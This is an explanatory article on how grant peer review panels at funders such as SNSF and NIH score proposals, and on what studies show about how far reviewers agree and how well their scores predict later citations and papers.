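# Do expert grant review panels identify the most promising research?

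## How grant panels decide, and what choosing well would mean

In grant peer review, experts judge research proposals to help a funder that cannot support every applicant decide which ones to fund. Public agencies, charities and private foundations all use it. In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council had almost $40 billion between them. They awarded most of it to outside researchers after expert committees vetted the applications, according to *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Science in the Classroom's annotated reprint of a study of NIH grants by Danielle Li and Leila Agha.

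A panel can follow a careful procedure and still pick the wrong research. Because of this concern, some funders draw lots among proposals that pass an expert screening. The same concern applies to the small panels that fund research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

### From submission to the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), a public funder, sets out each step from submission to decision in its *Evaluation procedure*. When a biologist submits a proposal, staff first check that it meets the formal requirements. Staff and the responsible panel then look for at least two external reviewers, experts who score the proposal in writing but take no part in the funding decision. Most of them work abroad, because the foundation wants people with no ties to the applicant. The biologist may also name people who should not review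 the proposal, if there are objective reasons. Each external reviewer works alone, rating the proposal from 1 to 9 (9 is best) on criteria such as relevance, originality and the applicant's track record, and then giving it an overall rating.

The proposal next goes to the panel, a committee of experts that compares proposals and recommends which to fund. At least two members study it closely. They judge whether the external reviews are coherent and well argued, give their own ratings, and recommend an overall score to their colleagues. The panel may disagree with the external reviewers. At the meeting, these members present the proposal, the panel discusses it, and every member votes electronically, with the votes hidden until all are in. Clearly weak proposals can skip the discussion, but the panel should discuss at least half of the proposals it receives, and any member can bring one back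 for discussion.

Ranking proposals by their average score would be unfair to any that happened to face harsher markers, for instance because a generous panel member had a conflict of interest and could not vote. SNSF therefore uses a statistical model that adjusts for who scored each proposal and compares every proposal with every other. A committee then sets the funding line, the rank above which proposals are funded, based on the money available. If the line falls within a group of proposals of equal quality, the committee may draw lots among them or fund none of them.

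Other funders use different procedures, which affects how to interpret their scores. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK procedure in which external reviewers score proposals from 1 to 6, and those with low averages never reach the panel. Panel members read the external reviews, score the remaining proposals from 0 to 10, and rank them without knowing where the cut-off will fall. Their scores are therefore not independent, and when two members give similar scores, part of the similarity may come from having read the same reviews.

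### The NIH percentile

Much of the best evidence on panels comes from NIH, where the scale runs the opposite way, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). NIH also has no separate layer of external reviewers. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three members of a review group write critiques and give preliminary scores, and the group normally discusses the better-scoring half of its applications. All voting members then score each discussed application, including members who wrote no critique of it. Staff average the votes, round to one decimal place and multiply by ten. In an example from *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute (NIAID), an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13.

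Review groups differ in how strictly they score, so NIH converts many scores into percentiles. *Success Rate, Percentile Ranks and Grant Budgets*, from NIH's institute for general medical sciences (NIGMS), explains that a percentile is an application's rank among all the scores the same group gave at its last three meetings. Lower is better, so an application at the 5th percentile did better than about 95% of those it competed with. Applications that never received a score still count, at the worst end of the range, according to the older NIH explainer *Comparison of Success Rates to Percentile Paylines*. A percentile is only a rank within one group, so if one group attracts stronger applications than another, an application at its 20th percentile could be better science than one at the other group's 10th.

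When the cut-off is the 20th percentile, more than one application in five can succeed. NIGMS funded 28.3% of applications for R01 grants, NIH's main type of project grant, in 2017, and reports that its success rate is usually higher than the percentiles of the applications it funds. One reason is that an application revised and resubmitted within the same year counts twice in the percentiles but only once in the success rate.

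In the decades that Li and Agha studied, NIH generally funded applications in percentile order until the money ran out. About half of its institutes used to set a "payline", a score or percentile cutoff for funding, but NIH (2025) told them to stop relying on paylines from January 2026. In August 2026 the agency proposed withholding final scores even from its own programme staff, who would learn only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the undiscussed half. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores may not separate neighbouring applications in a ranking but still mark a real difference between the top and the bottom. A surge in applications has also cut the share that most review groups discuss to 30–35%, under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Findings about NIH percentiles therefore describe a system that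 relied on them more heavily than the present one does.

### Agreement, prediction and lean

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) observes that most criticisms of grant review concern its reliability, predictive validity or fairness. Reliability here means how similarly different reviewers score the same proposal. Predictive validity is how well scores given before the work match the value of its results. Fairness is part of a wider question, whether reviewers' errors lean in one direction, for example against unfamiliar ideas or towards applicants they know. It is easy to confuse these three, usually by assuming that scores must be worthless if reviewers disagree, or right if reviewers agree.

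A hypothetical panel shows why neither inference holds. Its three members score five proposals from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and can fund two. The last column shows what each project would be worth if funded, in arbitrary units.

| Proposal | Scores from the three members | Value of the results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7 | 40 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 30 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 80 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 60 |
| E | 2, 2, 2 | 10 |

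The three members agree perfectly, yet the panel funds A and B and gets results worth 70, when C and D would have brought 140. Suppose C and D rely on a method that none of the members trained in, and each member took off four points for that reason. Without the deduction, C would have scored 9 and D 8, and the panel would have chosen the best possible pair. Adding a fourth member with the same training would change nothing. This is a shared error, the same mistake made by several reviewers, which averaging their scores does not remove.

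Disagreement can be less harmful. If each member misjudges proposals at random, scoring some too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel in the average. A panel that disagrees in this way may well choose better than the unanimous one above.

Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, give this a mathematical form. They treat each score as the proposal's true quality plus an error that is independent from one reviewer to the next. Agreement is then a fraction:

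agreement = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When reviewers' errors are large, the fraction is small, and scores cannot track quality closely even if reviewers are looking for exactly the right thing. But the formula cannot detect an error that every reviewer makes. Reviewers of the five proposals do not disagree, so the formula gives a perfect 1 and counts the four-point deduction as part of the proposals' quality. Bartoš and Martinková therefore treat the error rates they calculate from agreement as a minimum, to which any lack of validity adds. They also explain that researchers so often study agreement anyway because the real measure of success may not be available for decades, or because experts may not accept any one measure.

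### What "promising" can mean

Whether panels find the most promising research depends on what "promising" means, and funders' instructions allow several meanings. NIAID's guide defines impact as the chance that a project will strongly affect its field, and it lets reviewers weigh the separate criteria as they see fit. Reviewers therefore have to guess both how likely a proposal is to succeed and how much its success would be worth, as Thelwall and colleagues point out. Two reviewers can make the same guesses and still combine them differently.

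Suppose a mapping project and a vaccine project cost the same. The mapping project is nearly certain to produce results worth 40. The vaccine project has a one in ten chance of producing results worth 200 and will otherwise produce 10, so its average is 29. A funder who wants the best average result should pick the mapping project, but one who wants the best chance of an exceptional result, say one worth more than 100, should pick the vaccine project because only it could produce one.

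A funder may instead want its money to make the largest difference, which depends on what would happen without the grant. Suppose the mapping team has other income and would produce work worth 30 anyway, while the vaccine project would never start. The grant adds 10 to the mapping project and 29 to the vaccine project. But if a wealthy foundation would otherwise pay for the vaccine work in full, a grant there adds nothing, and the mapping project is the better choice. Because this can change while the proposals stay the same, a reviewer who has only the proposals can hardly judge this kind of promise.

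In the Li and Agha study that Science in the Classroom reprints, papers from the median NIH grant received 116 citations, while the mean was 291 because a minority of grants were very highly cited. A panel could be good at avoiding failures but poor at spotting that minority, or the reverse, and a single measure of how well scores predict results would not show which. Li and Agha also separate choosing well from the effect of the money itself by comparing funded projects only with one another. A grant lets a researcher keep a laboratory and support students, so it may raise output even if reviewers chose badly.

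According to the systematic review *Criteria for assessing grant applications* (2019), researchers who study peer review have concentrated on its reliability, fairness and predictive validity, and have done little work on which criteria reviewers should use.

### Why correlations shrink among funded projects

Studies of prediction usually report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. At 1, higher scores go with proportionately better results. At 0, there is no straight-line relation, and at −1, higher scores go with proportionately worse results. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in results that a straight-line relation with scores accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 means that scores account for a quarter of the variation.

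Across the five proposals in the table, the correlation between score and value is about 0.3. It is positive only because the panel correctly ranked proposal E last. Among the other four, the correlation is about −0.6, so the panel recognised the poor proposal but ranked the good ones in roughly the reverse order of their value.

Wang (2026) stresses in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that funders have scores for every application but can observe results only for the projects they paid for. This leads to range restriction, in which a correlation weakens because a study covers only a narrow, high-scoring part of the proposals. Small (2017) gives an everyday example in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*. Anyone who studied only college students of the usual age would find that age hardly affects running speed, although toddlers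 and people in their eighties are plainly slower.

For grants the size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that scores correlate 0.5 with results among all applicants, that both follow the normal bell curve, and that the funder pays for the top fifth. Scores within that fifth are bunched together, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) only 0.47 times that of the whole field. Everything else that makes projects turn out differently, from luck to skills the reviewers missed, varies as much as before. If R is the correlation among all applicants and u the ratio of the two spreads, the correlation r among funded projects is

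r = R × u / √(1 − R² + R² × u²) = 0.5 × 0.47 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.47²) ≈ 0.26

The share of variation that scores account for drops from 25% to about 7%, even though the panel's skill has not changed. Its funded projects average 0.7 standard deviations above the typical applicant's result, compared with 0 for choosing at random and 1.4 for perfect foresight.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) used Li and Agha's data, which already covered only funded grants, and kept the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better. They narrowed the range on purpose, because paylines seldom went beyond the 20th percentile and the hard choices fell inside it. This is a fair way to test whether panels can rank strong proposals, but a poor way to test whether they can tell strong proposals from weak ones. Some of the disagreement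 over peer review comes from treating these as a single test.

Reversing the formula gives an estimate of the correlation among all applicants, a correction described in RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of university admissions tests, warns against trusting the estimate unless the relation between scores and results is a straight line and the scatter around it is equally wide at every score. Neither assumption can be checked below the funding line, where there are no results, and citation counts as skewed as NIH's make equal scatter doubtful.

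Funders also consider more than the score. According to Fang and colleagues, 13% of the R01 applications that NIH funded in 2003–2007 had scores worse than the payline. Somebody presumably saw another merit in these applications, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary low-scoring proposals would have done. In Small's simulations of university admissions, selecting on several traits with the wrong weights could reduce the correlation between one useful trait and later performance to zero or below.

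As a remedy, *Predictive validities* proposes admitting a random sample of applicants regardless of their test scores and seeing how they do. For a research funder, that would mean paying for some proposals its own panel had rated poor.

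## How far reviewers of the same proposal agree

Disagreement between reviewers limits how well a panel can choose and makes an applicant's chances depend more on who reads the proposal.

### One reviewer and the average of several

Bartoš and Martinková measure agreement for a single reviewer as the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between proposals, so a value of 0.2 means that these differences account for a fifth of it. This share is also the expected correlation between the scores of two reviewers picked at random.

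Funders rarely rely on one reviewer. Averaging the scores of n independent reviewers leaves the differences between proposals as they were and divides the variance of the errors by n. If r is single-reviewer agreement and the total variance is 1, proposals contribute r and errors contribute 1 − r, so the agreement R of the average is

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With r at 0.2, three reviewers give 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. Solving for n shows how many reviewers a funder needs to reach a target:

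n = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For a target of 0.8, that is 0.64/0.04, or sixteen reviewers.

| Agreement of one reviewer | Average of 2 | Average of 3 | Average of 4 | Average of 8 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The square root of R is the highest correlation that the average score can have with the proposals' true quality. This maximum is about 0.65 for three reviewers with an R of 0.43, and about 0.89 for sixteen reviewers with an R of 0.8. If the reviewers share an error, the actual correlation is lower, but R does not detect that error.

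Published agreement figures are easy to misread because some describe a single reviewer and others an average of several. An agreement of 0.2 is ordinary for a single reviewer but very poor for an average of three, because it implies a single-reviewer figure of only about 0.08.

### What funders' own scores show

In the classic experiment, reported in *Chance and consensus in peer review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers evaluate 150 proposals submitted to the US National Science Foundation. They concluded that winning a grant depended to a large extent on chance. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee still cite the study in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability* for the idea that funding decisions reflect "the luck of the reviewer draw".

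*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier agreement figures of 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer at the National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. The figures are higher for averaged scores, as the formula predicts. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a report of a randomised trial, gives averaged figures of 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian fund, depending on the research area.

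Hesselberg and colleagues also collected an unusually large set of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and used 89,284 of them in their main analysis. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. Agreement, measured as the reliability of a single reviewer's score, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders used three to five reviewers per application on average, which raised the reliability of the mean score to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, they would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years.

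At one of the four funders, a foundation called Dam, reviewers differed from an application's mean score by 0.54 points on average, the smallest difference of the four. Yet Dam also had the lowest single-reviewer agreement, 0.18. Its scores as a whole were tightly bunched, so even small differences between reviewers made up a large share of the total variance. Reviewers can therefore usually give similar scores and still produce a ranking that other reviewers would not reproduce.

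*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reports one of the most favourable results in the literature. The experts who assessed each application for European Union research grants, usually three, agreed very closely even before they met. Pina and colleagues thought this might be partly because the applications were of high quality and received high scores. Hesselberg and colleagues list the study among those that measured agreement by how many points apart the experts' scores were. When nearly all applications score high, those scores can be close even if the experts disagree about which applications are best.

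British figures are close to the Norwegian ones. Thelwall and colleagues report that *Are Peer Reviews of Grant Proposals Reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2023) found a correlation of about 0.2 between reviewers of the same proposal, across some 4,000 social science proposals. Thelwall and colleagues' own data cover 2,267 applications made in 2023 to the UK research councils for social science and for engineering and physical science. In these data, the scores of two external reviewers correlated 0.24 on average. At that level of agreement, the average score of three reviewers would correlate roughly 0.49 with the average score of another three.

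Panel members in the same data agreed more, with a mean correlation of 0.38, even though they scored only shortlisted proposals, and this narrower range should have lowered the correlation. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members may interpret the scale more consistently than occasional reviewers do. Some of the agreement may also come from having read the same external reviews, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.51 across the four funding calls.

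The same study tested whether a language model could score proposals about as well as a reviewer. Scores from the best of the six models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of an individual external reviewer, a little below the 0.24 between two such reviewers. The model's correlation with an individual panel member was 0.14, against 0.38 between two members. The researchers averaged ten runs with varied wording, which removed some of the model's random error, while each human gave one score. But the model was given only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while the humans had the whole application. The funder also required models that could run offline in a secure environment, and the available hardware limited them to a modest size. The result is a lower bound on how well language models can do this task.

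Matching a reviewer's judgement is also not evidence that the model can identify good research. Reviewers agree so little with each other that this is a weak test, and a model could pass it by picking up the same fashions in proposal writing.

### Do NIH reviewers agree at all?

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found far lower agreement than any of these. The study recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, each of which received about three ratings. Single-reviewer agreement was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, and the written critiques did not agree either. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Other researchers later cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

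However, all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, either at the first attempt or after revision. Erosheva and colleagues replied that this range restriction alone could produce an agreement figure near zero, because strong proposals differ less from one another while reviewers' errors stay just as large. The usual method of estimating agreement can also miss agreement that exists. It compares how much the proposals' average scores differ with how much reviewers of the same proposal differ, and it returns exactly zero if the averages vary no more than errors alone would make them. With only three reviewers per proposal, this can easily happen when true agreement is above zero.

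They showed this with a complete set of 72 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, each reviewed by three people. Single-reviewer agreement was 0.37 across the full set, but it was at or near zero among the best-scoring applications. In 2021 the three researchers published a fuller analysis, which added a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications and found almost the same pattern. Agreement was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three, and it fell to zero when they excluded roughly the worst-scoring 30% of applications.

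That last demonstration probably overstates how much range restriction explains, because it selects the top applications using the same scores whose agreement it then measures. Many applications reach the top because their three reviewers happened to be generous, and selecting on those scores automatically narrows the spread of the averages. The 25 applications in the mock review had qualified through an earlier panel's review and were then scored by new reviewers, a kind of selection that reduces agreement less. Suppose single-reviewer agreement is 0.34 in the whole field, scores are normally distributed, and an earlier group of three reviewers selects the top fifth. Agreement among new reviewers should then fall to about 0.21, which is still above the top of the interval that Pier and colleagues reported.

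A larger experiment also found agreement lower than range restriction alone would suggest. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each, so having too few reviewers was hardly a problem. NIH eventually funded all 48, but for half of them the reviewers saw the earlier version that NIH had rejected. Agreement was 0.2 for the average of three reviewers' scores, and reaching 0.5 would have taken twelve reviewers. Both figures correspond to a single-reviewer agreement of about 0.08. Reviewers agreed even less in how often their critiques used words of praise, doubt and the like, where reaching 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers.

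NIH reviewers probably agree moderately across all applications, but only slightly among those good enough to win funding. In the larger experiment, reviewers agreed somewhat more about the investigator than about other criteria, with agreement among three reviewers reaching about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were counting past papers and grants, which gives consistent answers whether or not it identifies good projects. The names on the proposals were invented, so real reviewers who recognise a famous applicant might agree more than these did, though agreement based on fame would not reflect well on the process.

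Reviewers seem better at spotting weak proposals than at ordering strong ones. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, set a hypothetical funding line at 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers agreed about which side of the line an application fell on for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of this contrast comes from where the line sits, since scores of 3 and 4 both mean rejection despite being a full point apart, while the smaller gap between 1.5 and 2.1 crosses the line. The contrast still matters because funders have to draw their lines among the best applications.

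Despite these results, reviewers may still be able to separate excellent applications from very good ones. Agencies ask them to rate each application on a scale that covers every possible submission, and most of that scale is of no use for comparing the best few. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers rate all the applications in one task and only the leading ones in another, but they had no data from a funder that works this way.

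### How many decisions would change

Under simple assumptions, one can use the level of agreement between reviewers to estimate how many successful applicants would lose out with different reviewers. Suppose single-reviewer agreement is 0.2, three reviewers score each proposal, scores follow a bell curve, and the funder supports the top fifth. A second set of three reviewers would choose about 40% of the same proposals, compared with 20% if the choice were made by lottery. With sixteen reviewers in each set, the overlap rises to only about 65%, because many proposals score close to the cutoff, where a small change in the average score can change the outcome.

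Wang reports that Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding Grant Proposals for Scientific Research*, resampled real scores from Australian panels many times to imitate the effect of drawing other reviewers. Of the 620 grants that had won funding, 59% would sometimes have lost. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications, or roughly 250, won under every draw, and chance helped to decide which others were funded. A grant that lost in one draw out of fifty would count towards the 59% just as one that lost in half of them would, so the figure does not show that 59% of awards would go to different applications if Australia ran the competition again, let alone that 59% were wrong.

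Wang also cites a 2006 study by Mayo and colleagues that examined how the same proposals fared with different pairs of reviewers. The top-ranked proposal would have missed the funding cut-off between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which pair assessed it.

Sorrell and colleagues (2018), whose figures Wang summarises, compared 1,561 external reviews of 280 applications with the decisions of the funder's board. They used the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen successful application above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.62 for a single reviewer's score and 0.75 for the mean score. Using more than four reviewers brought no material gain.

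Reviews beyond the fourth still add information. With a single-reviewer agreement of 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of the average score at 0.50 for four reviewers and 0.67 for eight. But this study defines "success" as approval by the board, which has its own priorities and makes its own errors, so there is a limit to how well any average of external reviews can predict its decisions. The finding therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a funder who leaves the final decision to a board learns little more about that decision from a fifth review.

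### Whether meeting improves agreement

Most of these figures come from reviewers working alone. Defenders of peer review can reasonably object that panels discuss proposals, and that discussion may correct a misreading that an average of individual scores would include. If discussion does bring out the facts about a proposal, two separate panels that discuss the same proposals should agree more closely afterward than before, which researchers can test.

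At the Academy of Finland, a public research funder, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels and gave both the same 65 health research applications. According to Wang, the two panels agreed no better after discussion than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores did.

In an American experiment, *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four mock panels, which assessed cancer research applications from a common pool of 25. Three members of each panel reviewed each of its applications, and the panel discussed the better-scoring half. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

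| Stage | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| First scores of the three assigned reviewers | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| The same three reviewers after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Final scores of the whole panel | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion brought the reviewers within each panel closer together, but it did not bring the panels closer to each other, which the researchers had predicted it would. One application, given the pseudonym Molloy, shows how this can happen. In each of two panels, its three reviewers began with an average score of 3.0 on the NIH scale, where 1 is best. In one panel, the reviewers were about to settle on 4 each when the chair remarked that the discussion had raised serious concerns and that four was a very high score. All three changed to 5, and the panel's final score was 50. The other panel's final score was 30.

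NIH's rules produce some of the agreement within panels. Members who have not reviewed an application should score it within the range that its three reviewers announce, or declare that they are going outside it, so scores can converge without anyone changing their mind.

These votes are no longer independent, so the Spearman–Brown formula does not apply to them. For ten panel members with an agreement of 0.67, the formula would give their average an agreement of 0.95, yet one panel's final scores did not help predict another's. All ten members had heard the same three summaries and the same remarks from the chair, and averaging their scores cannot remove a mistake they all share. Hesselberg and colleagues note more generally that scores may move closer after a discussion because of deference or anchoring, without carrying any extra information about the proposals.

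The evidence that discussion fails to bring panels together is stronger than the evidence that it drives them apart. Only twelve applications were discussed by two or more of the mock panels, and the increase in the typical gap between panels, from 0.7 to 1.3 points, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If discussion made review more accurate, the panels' scores should have converged, but neither experiment found that they did.

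Meetings change relatively few decisions. Carpenter and colleagues (2015), again in Wang's account, found across a large set of panels that discussion moved about one application in ten across an assumed funding line, more often down than up. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, reports a bigger shift at a national funder with a two-phase process, where only 13 of the 25 proposals that scored best after the second phase had been in the top 25 after the first. The funder's reviewers included patients and other stakeholders, who appeared to score more critically than the scientists, and the change reflects their influence as well as the effect of discussion.

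Panel meetings may have benefits that have little to do with reliability. Thelwall and colleagues, citing Oxley's *Meetings That Matter* (2025) among other work, suggest that panel members can throw out a review that is obviously biased or incompetent. They can also consider the field as a whole, for instance by supporting qualitative as well as quantitative research, which a reviewer of a single proposal cannot do, and they can decide between proposals with tied or nearly tied scores. Studies that only compare scores before and after a meeting would miss these benefits.

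### Noise and differences in values

Low agreement can reflect reviewers' different priorities rather than mistakes. Two reviewers can read a proposal correctly and make the same forecast of what it will achieve, but score it differently because one cares more about patients and the other about theory. Averaging their scores treats this difference the same way as one caused by careless reading.

Hesselberg and colleagues sort the possible causes of disagreement with a scheme from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*. Some reviewers are harsher than others on everything (level noise). Some are harsh on particular kinds of proposal, such as those that rely on interviews (pattern noise). The same reviewer might also give the same proposal a different score on another day (occasion noise). Differences in values would show up mostly as pattern noise, since a reviewer who holds a view about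 what research is for will apply it consistently.

In Norway, correcting scores for how harsh each reviewer was in general would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so an adjustment like the one SNSF makes for strict and lenient reviewers would have helped those four funders very little. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Reviews by specialists in the application's field showed about 15% more disagreement than other reviews. This suggests that ignorance of the field isn't the main cause of disagreement, although funders may also send specialists the most difficult applications.

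Reviewers disagree on the separate criteria as well as on the overall score. This suggests that differences in values are not the main cause, since reviewers who saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently should disagree only on the overall score. Forscher and colleagues estimated that, for every criterion except the investigator, a funder would need at least ten reviewers to bring agreement up to 0.5. For significance, the criterion most open to differences in values, the estimate was 17 or 21, depending on the measure. But the project's methods, on which one would expect more agreement, also needed ten or more.

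Turning an opinion into a number is a further source of disagreement. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers behind the 25-application study as saying that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves, but that different people translated the number of weaknesses into scores in different ways. Careful reviewers who agree on what a proposal is worth can therefore still score it differently. Clearer descriptions of what a 3 or a 5 means might reduce these differences, though there is little evidence that training reviewers helps. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review that found only ten controlled trials of such training, across grants and journals, and no clear sign that any method works.

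How a funder should respond to disagreement depends on its cause. Adding reviewers helps with random error, but when reviewers differ in their values, it yields a compromise that perhaps none of them would defend, and the funder never learns that it had a choice to make. Steven Hill, taking up another scholar's argument in *peer review agreement*, objects for this reason to turning opinions into numbers early and wants reviewers to explore their differences in discussion first. The experiments with duplicate panels suggest caution, because two panels can discuss the same difference and settle it in opposite ways.

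Hesselberg and colleagues argue that if a plausible change of reviewers would reverse the decision, the process is unreliable, whether the reviewers differ through error or honest conviction. A funder can reduce the effect of luck on which outlooks count without suppressing honest differences. For example, if it sent every medical proposal to one statistician and one practising doctor, the two might still disagree, but every applicant would face the same mix of outlooks.

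## How well scores predict the results of funded projects

Reviewers who agree only slightly can still, on average, favour the better research. Two teams tested this using the same NIH grants. In 2015 Li and Agha reported that grants with better scores tended to produce better results. The next year Fang, Bowen and Casadevall concluded that the scores predict results poorly.

### Better scores, more citations

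Li and Agha studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. They estimated how much these counts fell as an application's percentile got worse.

Older grants have had longer to collect citations, and papers in some fields are cited more than in others, so Li and Agha compared grants scored by the same review group in the same year and assigned to the same NIH institute. Reviewers might also favor well-known applicants, whose papers attract citations anyway. Li and Agha therefore adjusted for the applicant's publications over the previous five years, counting only citations that reviewers could have known about at the time, and then for several other signs of standing. The table shows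 the drop in results associated with a percentile about ten points worse, one standard deviation among the funded grants.

| What Li and Agha held constant | Fewer citations | Fewer papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Review group, year and NIH institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| All of that, plus the applicant's publication record | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| All of that, plus degrees, career stage, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 14.8% | 7.3% |

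Applicants' publication records explain some of the link between scores and citations, but most of it remains among applicants who looked equally accomplished on paper. Li and Agha call this remainder the "value-added" of peer review, because a funder could not have predicted it from CVs. The link in the last row is hardly different from the one in the row above, whereas it should have been much weaker if panels were merely rewarding prestige. The link was also just as strong among applicants who had never held an NIH grant. Lars Lefgren, an economist interviewed for Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, took the results to suggest that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

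Panels were even better at identifying exceptional work. With all controls included, grants scored ten percentile points worse produced 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year, 16% fewer among the top 5%, and 14% fewer patents. The relationship was steepest among the best-scored grants. A grant with a percentile near zero produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than one at the 10th percentile, and the average grant produced 0.05 such papers in total. The difference between grants at the 20th and 30th percentiles was only 0.0004.

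Scores did not help avoid rarely cited papers, and better-scored grants even produced slightly more papers in the bottom half of the citation ranking. The blog Nintil suggests that a funder could therefore use publication counts to select a pool of good scientists and use reviewers only to choose among them. The data don't fully support this because they cover only grants that were funded, and panels may screen out weak research mainly by rejecting applications.

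### A second look at the best-scored grants

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall) tested how well percentile scores separated more-cited from less-cited grants among 102,740 grants in the best 20 percentiles. The dividing line was 128 citations, roughly the median. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, zero, 17% produced no citations. Only grants at the 2nd percentile or better clearly stood out from all those with worse scores.

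Fang and colleagues give the example of a funder that can afford half of these grants and chooses by percentile. A grant from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of selection, compared with 50% if the funder chose at random. The 58% figure seems high, because an AUC of 0.54 would ordinarily imply about 53%. Rounding percentiles to whole numbers leaves many grants tied at the cut-off, which may explain the difference.

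Yet in the same reanalysis, citations clearly fell as scores worsened, by 9.6 for each percentile point. A grant at the 15th percentile therefore received about 96 fewer citations, on average, than one at the 5th. That difference is large compared with the group's median of 128 citations, but small compared with the variation between individual grants, whose citations had a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's full sample. An analyst with 100,000 grants can measure the average difference precisely, but it is little help in predicting which of two applications will lead to more citations.

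Another explanation for the clash, from Fang and colleagues, is that Li and Agha's sample included many grants with percentiles worse than 40, which would have no chance of funding today. The blog Nintil calls this implausible because the published charts show the relation holding among the best-scored grants too. Li and Agha's supplement supports the blog's view. Among grants at the 15th percentile or better, each percentile point worse was associated with 2.9% fewer citations, compared with 1.6% in the whole sample, so including poorly scored grants weakened the trend, if anything.

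The reanalysis raises another, stronger caveat, though it applies mostly to the reanalysis's own figures. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH's funding lines tightened. Later grants therefore tend to have both better percentiles and more citations, which would produce a correlation even if reviewers had no skill. Fang and colleagues could not adjust citations for the year of the award, but Li and Agha did, and the link between percentiles and citations did not weaken.

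### What a weak correlation is worth

The reanalysis implies a correlation of about 0.09 between percentile and citations among the top fifth of applications. If the doubtful assumptions behind the correction for range restriction hold, the correlation across all applications would be about twice as large, so 0.2 is a reasonable working figure.

Suppose that scores and results both follow a bell curve and correlate at r = 0.2. Take two proposals at random and fund both. The chance that the better-scored one also turns out better is

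1/2 + arcsin(r)/π = 0.5 + 0.201/3.142 ≈ 0.56

Choosing between two applicants by score is arguably not much better than a coin toss. If their scores were close, say half a standard deviation apart, the higher-scoring project would have only a 53% chance of producing better results than the other.

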